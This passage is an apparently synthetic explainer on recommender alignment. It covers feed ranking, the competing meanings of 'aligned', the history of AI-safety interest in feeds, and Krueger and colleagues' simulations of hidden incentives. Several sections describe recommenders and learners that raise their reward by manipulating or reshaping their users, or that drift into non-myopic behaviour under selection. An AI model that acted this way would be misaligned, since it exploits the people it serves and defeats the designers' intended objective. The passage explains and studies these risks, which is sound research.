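# Recommender Alignment Research as an Early Empirical Precursor to AI Alignment

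## What is a recommender system, and what would it mean to align one?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a very large set and orders them for a user. Examples include the Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and the rows of films on Netflix. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query, so the company that runs it can decide almost freely what appears. Amazon launched the first large and widely known online recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies made the technique central to their products only in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

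From about 2017, some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, began to treat these feeds as an early case of a problem they expected to see again in more capable machines. A feed pursues a numerical target for billions of people. That target is not quite what anyone wants, and the people whose behaviour supplies the numbers may change in the process. In this literature, alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it serves, or society, want from it. Judging how far a feed falls short of that requires knowing what it computes.

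### How a feed chooses

Platforms keep many details of their recommenders secret, but the general design is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same stages across platforms.

Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the law or the platform's rules. Millions of items may remain, so a fast and fairly crude step called candidate generation cuts them to about 500 that the user might care for. This step often uses a small model that imitates the larger one used later. The number of candidates varies. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the published code of X, formerly Twitter, and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the main feed.

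A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or linger over each candidate post. Such recorded behaviour, including clicks and time spent, is called engagement. The model is trained on logs of past behaviour, and its predictions roughly reflect how similar users responded to similar posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions are poor for any one person and any one post. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

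Next the system turns the predictions into a single number by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the notes to its published code, and gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting an author. Most platforms add further terms, such as a penalty for pages that exist only to carry advertisements, so they don't rank by engagement alone. The system sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order for variety so that one prolific author does not fill the screen, and shows the user the top of the list.

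In the last stage, the system logs what the user did with each post on the screen, and those records become training data. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that the company's earlier ranking model learned from three weeks of displayed posts, each labelled with the member's actions, and then from new records added every day. To save computation, the engineers kept only about one in ten of the posts that drew no click. The model therefore learns from responses to its own selections and gets no such records for posts that were never shown.

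### One ranking by hand

Suppose a user has two candidate posts, a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's angry complaint about parking. The invented figures below show how many likes, comments and shares the model predicts if it showed each post to this user 1,000 times, which is the probability of each action multiplied by 1,000.

| Post | Likes (weight 1) | Comments (weight 3) | Shares (weight 5) | Score |
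|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 60 | 4 | 2 | 60 + 12 + 10 = 82 |
| Parking complaint | 20 | 12 | 3 | 20 + 36 + 15 = 71 |

The photograph goes on top. Suppose the company decides that comments indicate a lively community and raises their weight from 3 to 10. The photograph then scores 60 + 40 + 10 = 110 and the complaint scores 20 + 120 + 15 = 155, so the complaint moves to the top. The order changes at a comment weight of 4.375, where both posts score 87.5.

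The user, the posts and the predictions all stayed the same. This matters because engineers can check predictions against logs, but they can't read the right weights from them. If the model predicts 60 likes per thousand and the actual figure is 30, engineers can see the error in the logs and reduce it by retraining. The logs don't show whether a comment should count as much as three likes or ten, and they don't distinguish congratulations from insults unless someone has built a way to do so. Someone at the company therefore has to decide how to set the weights. Engineers may use their own judgement or, as Thorburn and colleagues note, have an algorithm search for the weights that do best on some overriding metric such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back. People outside the company rarely learn which weights were chosen. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code release left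 out the weights the company actually uses.

### Targets and training

A company may want loyal users, revenue, or even a healthier public debate, but these goals don't determine which of two posts the software should show at a given moment. Companies rank posts by engagement because it can be measured within seconds of showing each one. Engagement serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what the company actually wants.

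In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. For a feed, the action is putting certain posts in a certain order. Reward is the number that training is meant to raise. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to maximise reward, often summed over many steps, so the policy can give up a little reward today for more next week. A myopic system trains only on the immediate result of each action. With the raised comment weight, a myopic recommender would show the parking complaint because it scores higher now. An RL recommender rewarded for a whole month of activity might show the photograph, if past trials suggested that users who see more posts from their friends come back more often.

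The ranking model described above is myopic in this sense because it learns to predict what a user will do with the post in front of them, but the company using it need not be myopic. LinkedIn adopted its new ranker after A/B tests, experiments in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product. Members with the new version spent 2.10% more time on the feed and produced 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares. A firm that keeps whichever version wins such tests can select for effects that build up over the length of the test, even though the model is not trained to produce them.

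Language models get much of their behaviour from a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Raters' judgements are more deliberate than clicks, but they are also a proxy. The two technologies have begun to merge. X now ranks posts with a model adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is working on a similar combination. But when LinkedIn's engineers tried asking a language model whether a member would click on each post, it never beat the existing ranker in live use.

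### Three meanings of "aligned"

Most writing on AI alignment assumes a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the system acts, but a feed has several. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines the recommender alignment problem as matching recommendations to the goals of users, the system's designers and society as a whole. Since a feed could serve its designers' goals perfectly and still fail users and society, the harder question is what it would mean to serve them too.

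The simplest answer is that an aligned recommender gives users what they choose now, on the assumption that people want what they click on. Choices are easy to observe, and a company that follows them is hard to accuse of paternalism. But *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that recommender research justifies itself by claiming to satisfy preferences, yet has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare relate. An article summarised in *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, says that we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices.

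Alternatively, an aligned recommender gives users what they would endorse on reflection. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, use the phrase "extrapolated volition" for what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. This often differs from what people choose in the moment. Many say, for example, that they watch more television than they approve of afterwards. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe the gap in terms of meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, but a click reflects only the enjoyment. Nobody can observe reflective endorsement directly. Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of their past month on the platform and asking how well it fits their goals, though this is much slower than counting clicks.

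Recommenders also affect people other than their users. Navigation software that sends drivers through a quiet neighbourhood may please the drivers but annoy the residents. A feed can affect the people who make the content, the people a post is about, and citizens who never open the app but live with the politics it helps to shape. In this sense, an aligned recommender makes recommendations that are good for these people too. Somebody must then decide whose interests count and how much, and Stray and colleagues warn that current practice privileges the problems and moral views of the designers and their social circles.

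*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) asks whether a platform should withhold dieting videos from a user who asks for them, if it can infer that she has an eating disorder and research links such videos to bad outcomes for people like her. With a little added detail, each meaning of "aligned" puts a different video at the top of her feed. Suppose she will watch a crash-diet video to the end tonight if the feed offers one. In a calmer hour she would choose a former patient's video diary, which helps her keep eating. But the diary includes photographs from the worst months of the illness, and suppose that some viewers at an earlier stage take them as a model. The ranker learns from her viewing and goes by what similar users did with similar posts, so each diary video she finishes makes the ranker more likely to show the diary to those viewers.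 For their sake, the best thing to show her might be a programme about birds, though she would not put it first tonight or on reflection.

The platform cannot avoid choosing, because it has to put some video first. An inference about her would let it protect her, but she may not want a company to make it.

### The wrong target, and changed users

Research on recommender alignment turns on two worries, which are easy to run together.

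A recommender system can optimise the wrong target. Vendrov and Nixon argue that the most popular recommenders optimise for easily measured figures, such as clicks and time spent, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. (They later conceded that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was weak.) Clickbait is the standard example. Early systems ranked items by how likely the user was to click, which rewarded good headlines regardless of the content. Companies responded by measuring how long people stayed on the page. That may fix clickbait, but Stray and colleagues point out that a system built to maximise time in the app could increase addiction instead.

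The other worry is that the system changes its users so that the target is easier to reach. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or likes, whatever its cause. In the parking complaint example, with comments at a weight of 10, if a month of such posts makes the user quarrelsome, the expected number of comments per thousand showings might double from 12 to 24. The complaint's score would then rise from 155 to 275 because the user had changed, even though the system had become no better at finding posts for the original user.

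Either problem can occur without the other. A misleading headline works on readers whose tastes never change. A better target does not solve the second problem, because if a recommender is rewarded for the satisfaction users report after careful reflection, a policy that makes people easier to satisfy would score well. Asking users what they endorse is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the feed may already have changed them.

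Preference shifts are not bad in themselves. A listener whose playlist leads them to love jazz may be glad of the change. Ashton and Franklin argue that tracing a shift to the recommender doesn't settle whether it is bad, because recommenders can cause both welcome and unwelcome shifts, so one has to know what the user thinks of the change. Another question is whether the system had an incentive to cause the shift. A policy trained on reward summed over months could clearly earn more reward by changing its users' preferences. The incentive is less obvious for a myopic system, which might change people only as a by-product.

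The two worries also require different evidence. A one-day survey can show that a feed gives high rankings to items its users do not value. To show that the feed has changed its users, researchers must follow them over time and compare them with similar people who saw a different feed.

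## How did recommenders become a subject of AI safety research?

Until about 2017, AI safety writers who worried about manipulation mostly wrote about future machines, most famously in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Research on existing feeds was separate, and much of it concerned filter bubbles, Eli Pariser's 2011 name for feeds that show people an ever narrower range of opinions. Recommenders became a subject of AI safety research when a few people asked whether a feed already in use could learn to manipulate its users.

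### A curator that learns

In January 2017, the Oxford machine learning researchers Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter argued in *Unknowable Manipulators* that a social network could manipulate its users with only what companies already had: detailed records of every user, powerful learning methods and an immediate measure of how users respond. Manipulation by a superintelligence, they wrote, would require technology that nobody yet had.

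They described the software behind a feed, which they called a curator algorithm, as a reinforcement learner whose reward is the company's profit or a proxy for it, such as the time the user spends on the site each day. It chooses content based on what is on the screen and an estimate of what is going on in the user's mind. It might raise its reward by pleasing users or by exploiting them.

They illustrated the options with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another or put up posters of people enjoying themselves, but customers recognize the purpose of both. The owner can also hand out very salty free snacks, and most customers will never connect the snacks with their thirst. The researchers called this last approach third-order manipulation, meaning that it is indirect and its target does not see how it works. A curator paid to sell energy drinks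 might begin by advertising them to tired students before an exam. Over time, it might learn to show content that keeps students awake at night, because exhausted students buy more.

Albanie and colleagues argued from analogy and ran no experiment. A program trained on an Atari boxing game had learned to win by trapping its opponent in a corner, a trick its makers had not foreseen. During the 2016 US election campaign, companies seeking advertising revenue discovered by trial and error that fake political stories drew clicks, so they produced as many as they could. Albanie and colleagues thought that even a fairly simple curator could make the same discovery. As evidence that reinforcement learning suits feeds, they cited a 2010 paper by Lihong Li and colleagues on choosing news articles with a contextual bandit. This method learns by trial and error which item to show in which situation,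 but it normally optimizes only for immediate reward, whereas ruining a student's sleep to sell drinks would increase sales only after days or weeks.

As a stopgap, they proposed a partial firewall between the curator and the data on how users respond. Without that data, the curator cannot learn which manipulations work, but it also cannot learn which posts people like. They acknowledged that too strict a firewall would stop companies from improving their service.

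The same concern arose outside AI safety. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and colleagues, 2018) drew on ideas about nudging, persuasion and autonomy to examine software that controls what a user can see and whose objective depends on what the user then does.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, took a related complaint to a much larger public. In 2018 he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against products built to capture attention. According to the Center, people who discuss the future focus on when machines will overtake human abilities and miss a much earlier point, when technology overpowers human weaknesses. In June 2019 Harris testified at a US Senate hearing on persuasive technology, as did the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. In *Testifying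 at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, Wolfram pointed to the business model, in which advertisers provide the revenue and the people who use a feed aren't really its customers.

Harris's campaign was about incentives and didn't cover how to build a better recommender. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon knew of no nonprofit working on that technical problem.

### The case for working on recommenders

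Vendrov and Nixon published their argument in May 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. They wanted the movement to make recommender alignment one of its priorities. They listed harms that feeds might cause, but their main reason was that the work would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most intellectual tasks. They named five problems that recommenders and AGI share.

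| Problem for AGI | What recommenders offer |
|---|---|
| Staying reliable under attack | Intelligence agencies and marketers already attack large feeds, with far more resources than a company's own testers |
| Learning values from language | Users could state long-term goals in words, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends |
| Making good use of scarce human feedback | Millions of users supply feedback, some careful and some careless |
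| Communicating with people | A feed could explain its choices and ask users what they meant |
| Understanding human judgement | Platforms hold the largest records of real decisions and keep testing ways to combine ratings and votes |

They also expected faster feedback. Nobody could test an alignment method on an AGI, because none existed, and safety researchers were using toy environments such as small grid worlds. On a live feed, a method would be tested on millions of people with complicated preferences. Researchers could drop bad ideas sooner and develop a better sense of what works. Since better feeds would also be worth money, early successes might attract more funding.

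Vendrov and Nixon considered three explanations for why companies had not already built better feeds if they were worth money: aligned recommenders might not be profitable, they might be very hard to build, or the research might be a public good, which no single firm has enough reason to pay for. They settled on a mixture of the last two. They compared the situation to that of AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular for recognising images. Google had not funded AlexNet but invested heavily once it worked. They expected companies to adopt aligned recommenders in the same way, as soon as someone showed that these were practical and profitable, so outside researchers could only affect how soon that happened.

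Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring that point three years closer. In the best case, a single paper or prototype that took one person one to three years would bring it five years closer. In the worst case, the companies were already spending enough and any further effort would be wasted. They gave about a 30% chance that their whole picture was wrong enough to badly undermine the analysis.

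They then tried to value the work in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human experience per year. If aligned feeds made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million QALYs a year.

The benefit to AGI alignment was harder to estimate. They used estimates from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, that solving the AGI problem would be worth 3 billion QALYs a year and that doubling the effort then going into it would reduce the risk by about 1%. Then they guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem. Multiplying the 1% by this range gave a risk reduction of 0.01–0.1%, worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year.

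This multiplication is hard to justify, because the 1% is what a doubling of effort would achieve, whereas the 1–10% is a share of the entire problem. The 1–10% was also a guess based only on the technical overlap. Vendrov and his coauthor could imagine worlds in which the true share was 0.1% or 90%, and Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. The estimates are best read as a record of how two informed people compared the problems in 2019.

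Vendrov and Nixon also named three ways in which success could do damage:

- **False confidence.** If people come to see their feeds as kind and reliable, they may hand more decisions to AI systems. The methods that made feeds safe might then fail in more capable machines.
- **Dual use.** A company that can turn down the anger in a feed can also turn it up, and a system that knows a user's long-term goals can work its way deeper into that user's life.
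- **Partial alignment.** A feed that suppresses unpleasant emotions might suppress justified ones, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

The post won one of the Forum's prizes. In the comments, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender did not know what it would mean for recommenders to be unaligned. People surely preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones, the engineer wrote, and without a way to measure alignment, nobody could tell whether the work was making progress. This is a serious problem for the argument from fast feedback, because a live experiment can't show whether alignment has improved until someone has decided what to measure. One co-author thought companies would adopt a well-tested measure from researchers, even at some cost to short-term growth. The co-author pointed out that Twitter had asked researchers for ways to measure the health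 of its conversations.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the post gave little evidence of any harm. In response, the authors conceded in a note of 18 October 2021 that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not depend much on it. That is fair for the benefits for AGI, since engineers can practise on a system that does no harm, but less so for the estimate of a million QALYs a year, which assumed that existing feeds leave people worse off than aligned ones would.

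### Russell's claim

In October 2019, five months after that post, *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) brought the idea to a much wider readership. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, used social media to introduce the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective. He wrote that content-selection algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell argued that the solution for such an algorithm "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to look for items the user likes.

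The reasoning is that a feed can get more clicks from a predictable user. Suppose that each evening a user is equally likely to want sport, cookery or politics, and clicks only if the feed offers the right one. A feed that can't tell which she wants gets a click on one evening in three. If months of political posts left her wanting politics on nine evenings out of ten, the feed could offer politics every time and get a click on those nine. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is also predictable.

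Russell also claimed that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. An algorithm that learns to maximise its reward would therefore learn to push people towards extremes. Russell listed the consequences as including the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. Russell saw this as an early sign of what a more intelligent machine could do with a wrong objective.

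The passage cites no study of users. Its only support is an endnote about which learning methods would have the effect. According to the note, a simple supervised learner, a model trained to predict the labels in past data, may not change its users unless a company chooses between versions of it by A/B testing. Bandits and reinforcement learners will have the effect if they keep track of the user's state, either explicitly or through the history of the user's interactions. The note's claim is narrower than the main text's, because it makes the effect depend on how a company trains its feed. But it is still a claim about algorithms, with no data showing that extreme users are more predictable or that any feed had made its users more predictable.

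Russell's standing probably helped the claim to spread. Slate Star Codex, a blog that many people in AI safety read, presented the book in its *Book Review* (2020) as proof that top scientists now took the subject seriously. Some readers wanted evidence for the passage about social media. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, an April 2021 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that making people more predictable is hard and would probably gain a system very little compared with showing them what they already like.

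Nobody who answered produced a study showing that a deployed feed had made its users more predictable. One respondent cited a 2018 paper in which Facebook described using deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. This showed that a large platform had experimented with a method capable of some planning, though the respondent conceded that a myopic method might have done as well. Another reply gave the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so a feed that maximises clicks shows them more of it. They may become more extreme as a result, but the change does not benefit the system, which would have shown them the same posts without it.

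These explanations are hard to separate from a feed's recommendations alone, because both predict extreme content. The same commenter suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that users are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that polarises those who do. An algorithm that maximises immediate clicks will choose the first item, while one that has learned to forgo some clicks now to change its users for later gain might choose the second. zdgroff proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender and not another, then testing whether the first group had become more predictable. That experiment would show whether users change, but not whether the algorithm had any incentive to change them.

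### Hoang's argument for urgency

Vendrov and Nixon were interested in recommenders mainly because studying them could teach researchers about AGI. In February 2020 Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science communicator at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, went further and argued that aligning existing algorithms should be the top priority even for people who do not worry about AGI.

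Hoang began by observing that most good causes depend on what people know. Public health depends on whether parents trust vaccines, charity on whether donors have heard of the most effective organisations, and animal welfare on whether consumers know how farms work. A few algorithms now control much of the flow of this information. By Hoang's figures, two billion people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day, and recommendations accounted for 70% of that viewing. An aligned recommender would therefore help with nearly every other problem. For example, measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, so preventing a tenth of those deaths through better information would have saved 14,000 lives.

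The tenth was an assumption, and the argument depends on many like it. A commenter objected that Hoang had shown the work to be plausibly useful but had not compared it with anything else. In poor countries, well-known health measures save lives without any help from a recommender. Hoang replied that the influence of recommenders is very hard to quantify and cited Facebook's experiment on the emotional tone of its feed, which Albanie and colleagues had also cited. In Hoang's examples, an aligned recommender would promote vaccination, meat substitutes and careful reasoning about probabilities. It would serve what Hoang believed to be good for society, whether or not users had asked for it.

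Hoang cared about AGI and hoped that work on feeds would bring people into AI safety, because scientists, engineers and politicians who dismiss talk of superintelligence may still be willing to work on YouTube. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post, apparently Hoang, suggested that recommenders might be harder to align than AGI, because content creators adapt to every change in the ranking and researchers must get the objective right without an AGI to help them. For the same reasons, the commenter called recommenders a perfect place to practise alignment.

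### The Partnership on AI and Berkeley

Research became more regular in 2020, after earlier essays and forum posts, and much of it took place at two institutions. One was the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. In April, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) introduced the Partnership's project on what AI systems optimise for. The project aimed to document the metrics that companies were using and to encourage better ones. Stray acknowledged that alignment research usually concerns future AGI, but argued that existing narrow systems have alignment problems too. Stray also disclosed that Facebook and Google, both discussed in the post, were among the Partnership's funders.

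In Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a January 2021 follow-up, Stray traced many faults of recommenders to poor proxies and warned of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people make it a target. Partnership on AI's *Content Targeting and Ranking* lists four such pieces, the last from November 2021.

This work soon incorporated the earlier proposal from the Forum. A first version of *What are you optimizing for?* appeared at a 2020 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to Towards Data Science's *Recommender systems*. Stray and colleagues posted a new version in July 2021, with Vendrov and Nixon among its five authors. Another was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked with Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

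The Berkeley center was the other main site of this research. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes work there by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, who used simulations to study recommenders that shift their users' preferences. Stray later moved to Berkeley. Members of the center did not have to share Russell's view of social media. In *Human Compatible*, Russell thanks Rohin Shah, the critic of Vendrov and Nixon's evidence, as one of its members.

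### How much the two fields read each other

Recommender researchers had studied many of these problems before AI safety researchers took them up. By 2010 they were using trial and error to choose which news articles to show. In 2015 Facebook researchers published a study of how much its ranking and users' own choices each limited exposure to opposing political views. Others had shown that a website could steer its users by awarding badges. The Netflix engineer who commented on the Forum already assumed that what people say they want differs from what they watch. AI safety writers mainly added the question of whether training would reward a system for changing the person who uses it.

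Nobody seems to have counted the citations between the two fields, so the evidence comes from individual works. Albanie and colleagues list 66 references, which include Bostrom and other writers on superintelligence and several studies of how feeds affect people, but only one paper on how to build a recommender. Vendrov and Nixon name three AI safety works in their text and no paper from the recommender literature. Russell's endnote cites no research on recommenders. Up to 2019, these prominent AI safety arguments about recommenders made little use of research from the field that builds them. Differences in vocabulary probably contributed, since people at platforms and universities who worked on overlapping problems spoke of integrity, well-being, ethics or human rights, and seldom of alignment.

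After 2020, contact between the two fields is easier to see, though mostly in lists of authors. Carroll and colleagues presented an early version of their simulations in 2021 at RecSys, the recommender field's main conference. In 2023, Stray and colleagues published *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* in one of the field's journals. They came from Berkeley, the Partnership on AI, Meta, Google, Spotify and several universities, and included established recommender researchers such as Michael Ekstrand and Craig Boutilier. These joint papers show that the people who wrote them knew both literatures, but they are little evidence of how often other recommender researchers read or cited work on AI safety. The contact may have depended on very few people. Hadfield-Menell, for example, co-wrote the Partnership's paper on metrics, the Berkeley work on simulations and the paper on human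 values.

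## When does a learning system gain from changing its own users?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that a feed's effect on its users depends on how a company trains it, but he cited no experiment. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran several experiments in simulation to find out which training methods lead a system to exploit its influence on its own users. An earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, co-written with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, appeared at a machine learning workshop in 2019.

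### Two ways to predict clicks better

If a company scores a feed on how well it predicts clicks, the feed can raise its score by predicting users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs, such as its users, that the system's own outputs cause. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicted.

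Suppose half the readers of a news site click almost only on angry political stories, and the feed predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half read all sorts of things, and the feed predicts their clicks correctly only 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the second group leaves, accuracy rises to 90% although nobody's tastes have changed. This is covariate shift, in which different people use the system. If the second group stays but starts clicking like the first, accuracy also rises to 90%. This is concept shift, in which the same people respond differently to the same items. An engineer who looks only at overall accuracy can't tell which of these happened, or whether the model got better.

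A separate field studies performative prediction, meaning predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's error after release into two parts:

error after release = error on present users + (error on the users it produces − error on present users)

They call it learning when a model lowers its error on present users, and steering when it lowers the difference in brackets. Suppose the news site can choose between two models. The first gets 25% of present readers' clicks wrong and doesn't change the readers, so its error stays the same. The second promotes politics and gets 30% wrong at first, but it changes its readers until it gets only 10% wrong, which the formula splits into 30 + (10 − 30). An engineer who compares the models on existing logs will pick the first, while one who tries each model for several months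 on a separate group of readers will pick the second.

Routine retraining is closer to the comparison on logs, because each new model is fitted to users as the previous model influenced them. If users respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and some technical conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a model that best fits users as they behave under that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this outcome to an echo chamber, because no other model fits the resulting data better. Another model might still have a lower error once it was released and users had responded to it. Retraining can therefore change users without searching for the change that would lower the error most.

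Steering users also requires power over them. *Performative Power* (2022) describes how a powerful firm can lower its prediction error by steering people towards more predictable behaviour, whereas a firm without this power can only fit its model to how people already behave.

### When an incentive stays hidden

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when some behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. On the news site, the incentive to change readers is present because changing them would raise accuracy. Choosing a model by its accuracy on old logs hides this incentive, and the trial of several months reveals it. Even then, a model might not pursue the incentive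 if it had too little data to learn which stories drive varied readers away.

Engineers often hide incentives from models deliberately. For example, a model would score better on its final test if it memorised the answers, so engineers keep the test questions out of its training. Krueger and colleagues worried about incentives that engineers hide by accident. Someone who changes the training method for an unrelated reason, such as speed, might then expose the model to an incentive nobody knew about.

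A complicated system may fail to pursue an incentive only because it is too weak to do so. The researchers therefore built two very simple tests in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. They called these unit tests, after the programmer's term for a small check on one part of a program.

One test is a prediction task in which the learner guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next. A learner that keeps making the high guess fails the test, because it is making worse predictions now to make the next round easier.

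The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more reward in the current round than cooperating, whatever the previous move was. A learner trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect every time. But cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1, twice the immediate reward it gives up. Over ten rounds that begin after a cooperative move, steady cooperation gets a total reward of 0, while steady defection gets 1/2 in the first round and −1/2 in each of the other nine, for a total of −4.

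In this test, cooperation counts as failure because the designer wanted a myopic system. A learner that cooperates corresponds to a feed that gives up some clicks today because its users will be more responsive tomorrow.

### How myopic learners came to cooperate

Learners with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. It periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still trained only on immediate reward. But in large populations with frequent selection, many learners failed.

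Learners cooperated even when selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, because the last move in its own environment was cooperative, but the original defector earns −1/2. If we continue the example by hand, both defectors earn −1/2 in the following round, and selection begins to replace them with cooperators, which still earn 0. A defector therefore has one good round and then a series of bad ones. A learner that is cooperating now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to score well at the moment of selection.

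Krueger and colleagues suspected that a longer time horizon could also produce cooperation, so they tested the two explanations separately. To test the effect of the horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer RL algorithm that maximised total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

One experiment tested the correlation between past and present moves using Q-learning without any outer layer. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. This version put no weight on future reward and acted at random one time in ten. If cooperation and defection were equally common as previous moves, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner would defect. But a learner tends to repeat its previous move, so cooperation mostly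 follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and earns −1/2. The two estimates can end up almost equal, even though defecting would have earned 1/2 more in every round.

In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, ten failed by continuing to cooperate, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. However, the researchers had given each learner an artificial memory of one bad result from defecting and fixed its initial previous move as cooperation. Without this contrived start, the learner always defected. The experiment shows that a learner that gives no weight to the future can behave as if it did, but a failure rate of one in three from this start doesn't indicate how often this would happen in practice.

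Economists have found something similar when two Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), the learners sustained cooperation because their estimates tended to rise and fall together. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports that learners' rate of cooperation did not depend on how much they discounted future rewards. Neither paper repeats the unit test, in which a single learner plays against its own past, but both make it less surprising that setting the weight on future rewards to zero did not guarantee myopic behaviour.

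AI safety writers have since used the unit tests as a warning about training in general. *Non-myopia stories*, for example, describes 100 hypothetical AI stamp collectors, each of which updates its weights every ten days to collect more stamps. Every 50 days, an outer process replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. Although the updates favour quick gains, the copying can select for habits that yield more stamps later. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Krueger and colleagues for the possibility that population-based training could lead an AI forecaster to influence the events it forecasts.

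Like population-based training, A/B tests can select for effects on users that build up over time. The resemblance is limited, because learners trained that way failed often only when populations were large and selection was frequent, whereas a typical A/B test compares only a few versions. Only experiments on real feeds could show how strongly a company's testing selects for changes in users.

### The simulated news feed

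Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, the program draws a user at random, with more loyal types more likely to appear. A small neural network, trained only to predict clicks, chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. That user type's loyalty then grows in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article increases at the expense of its other interests.

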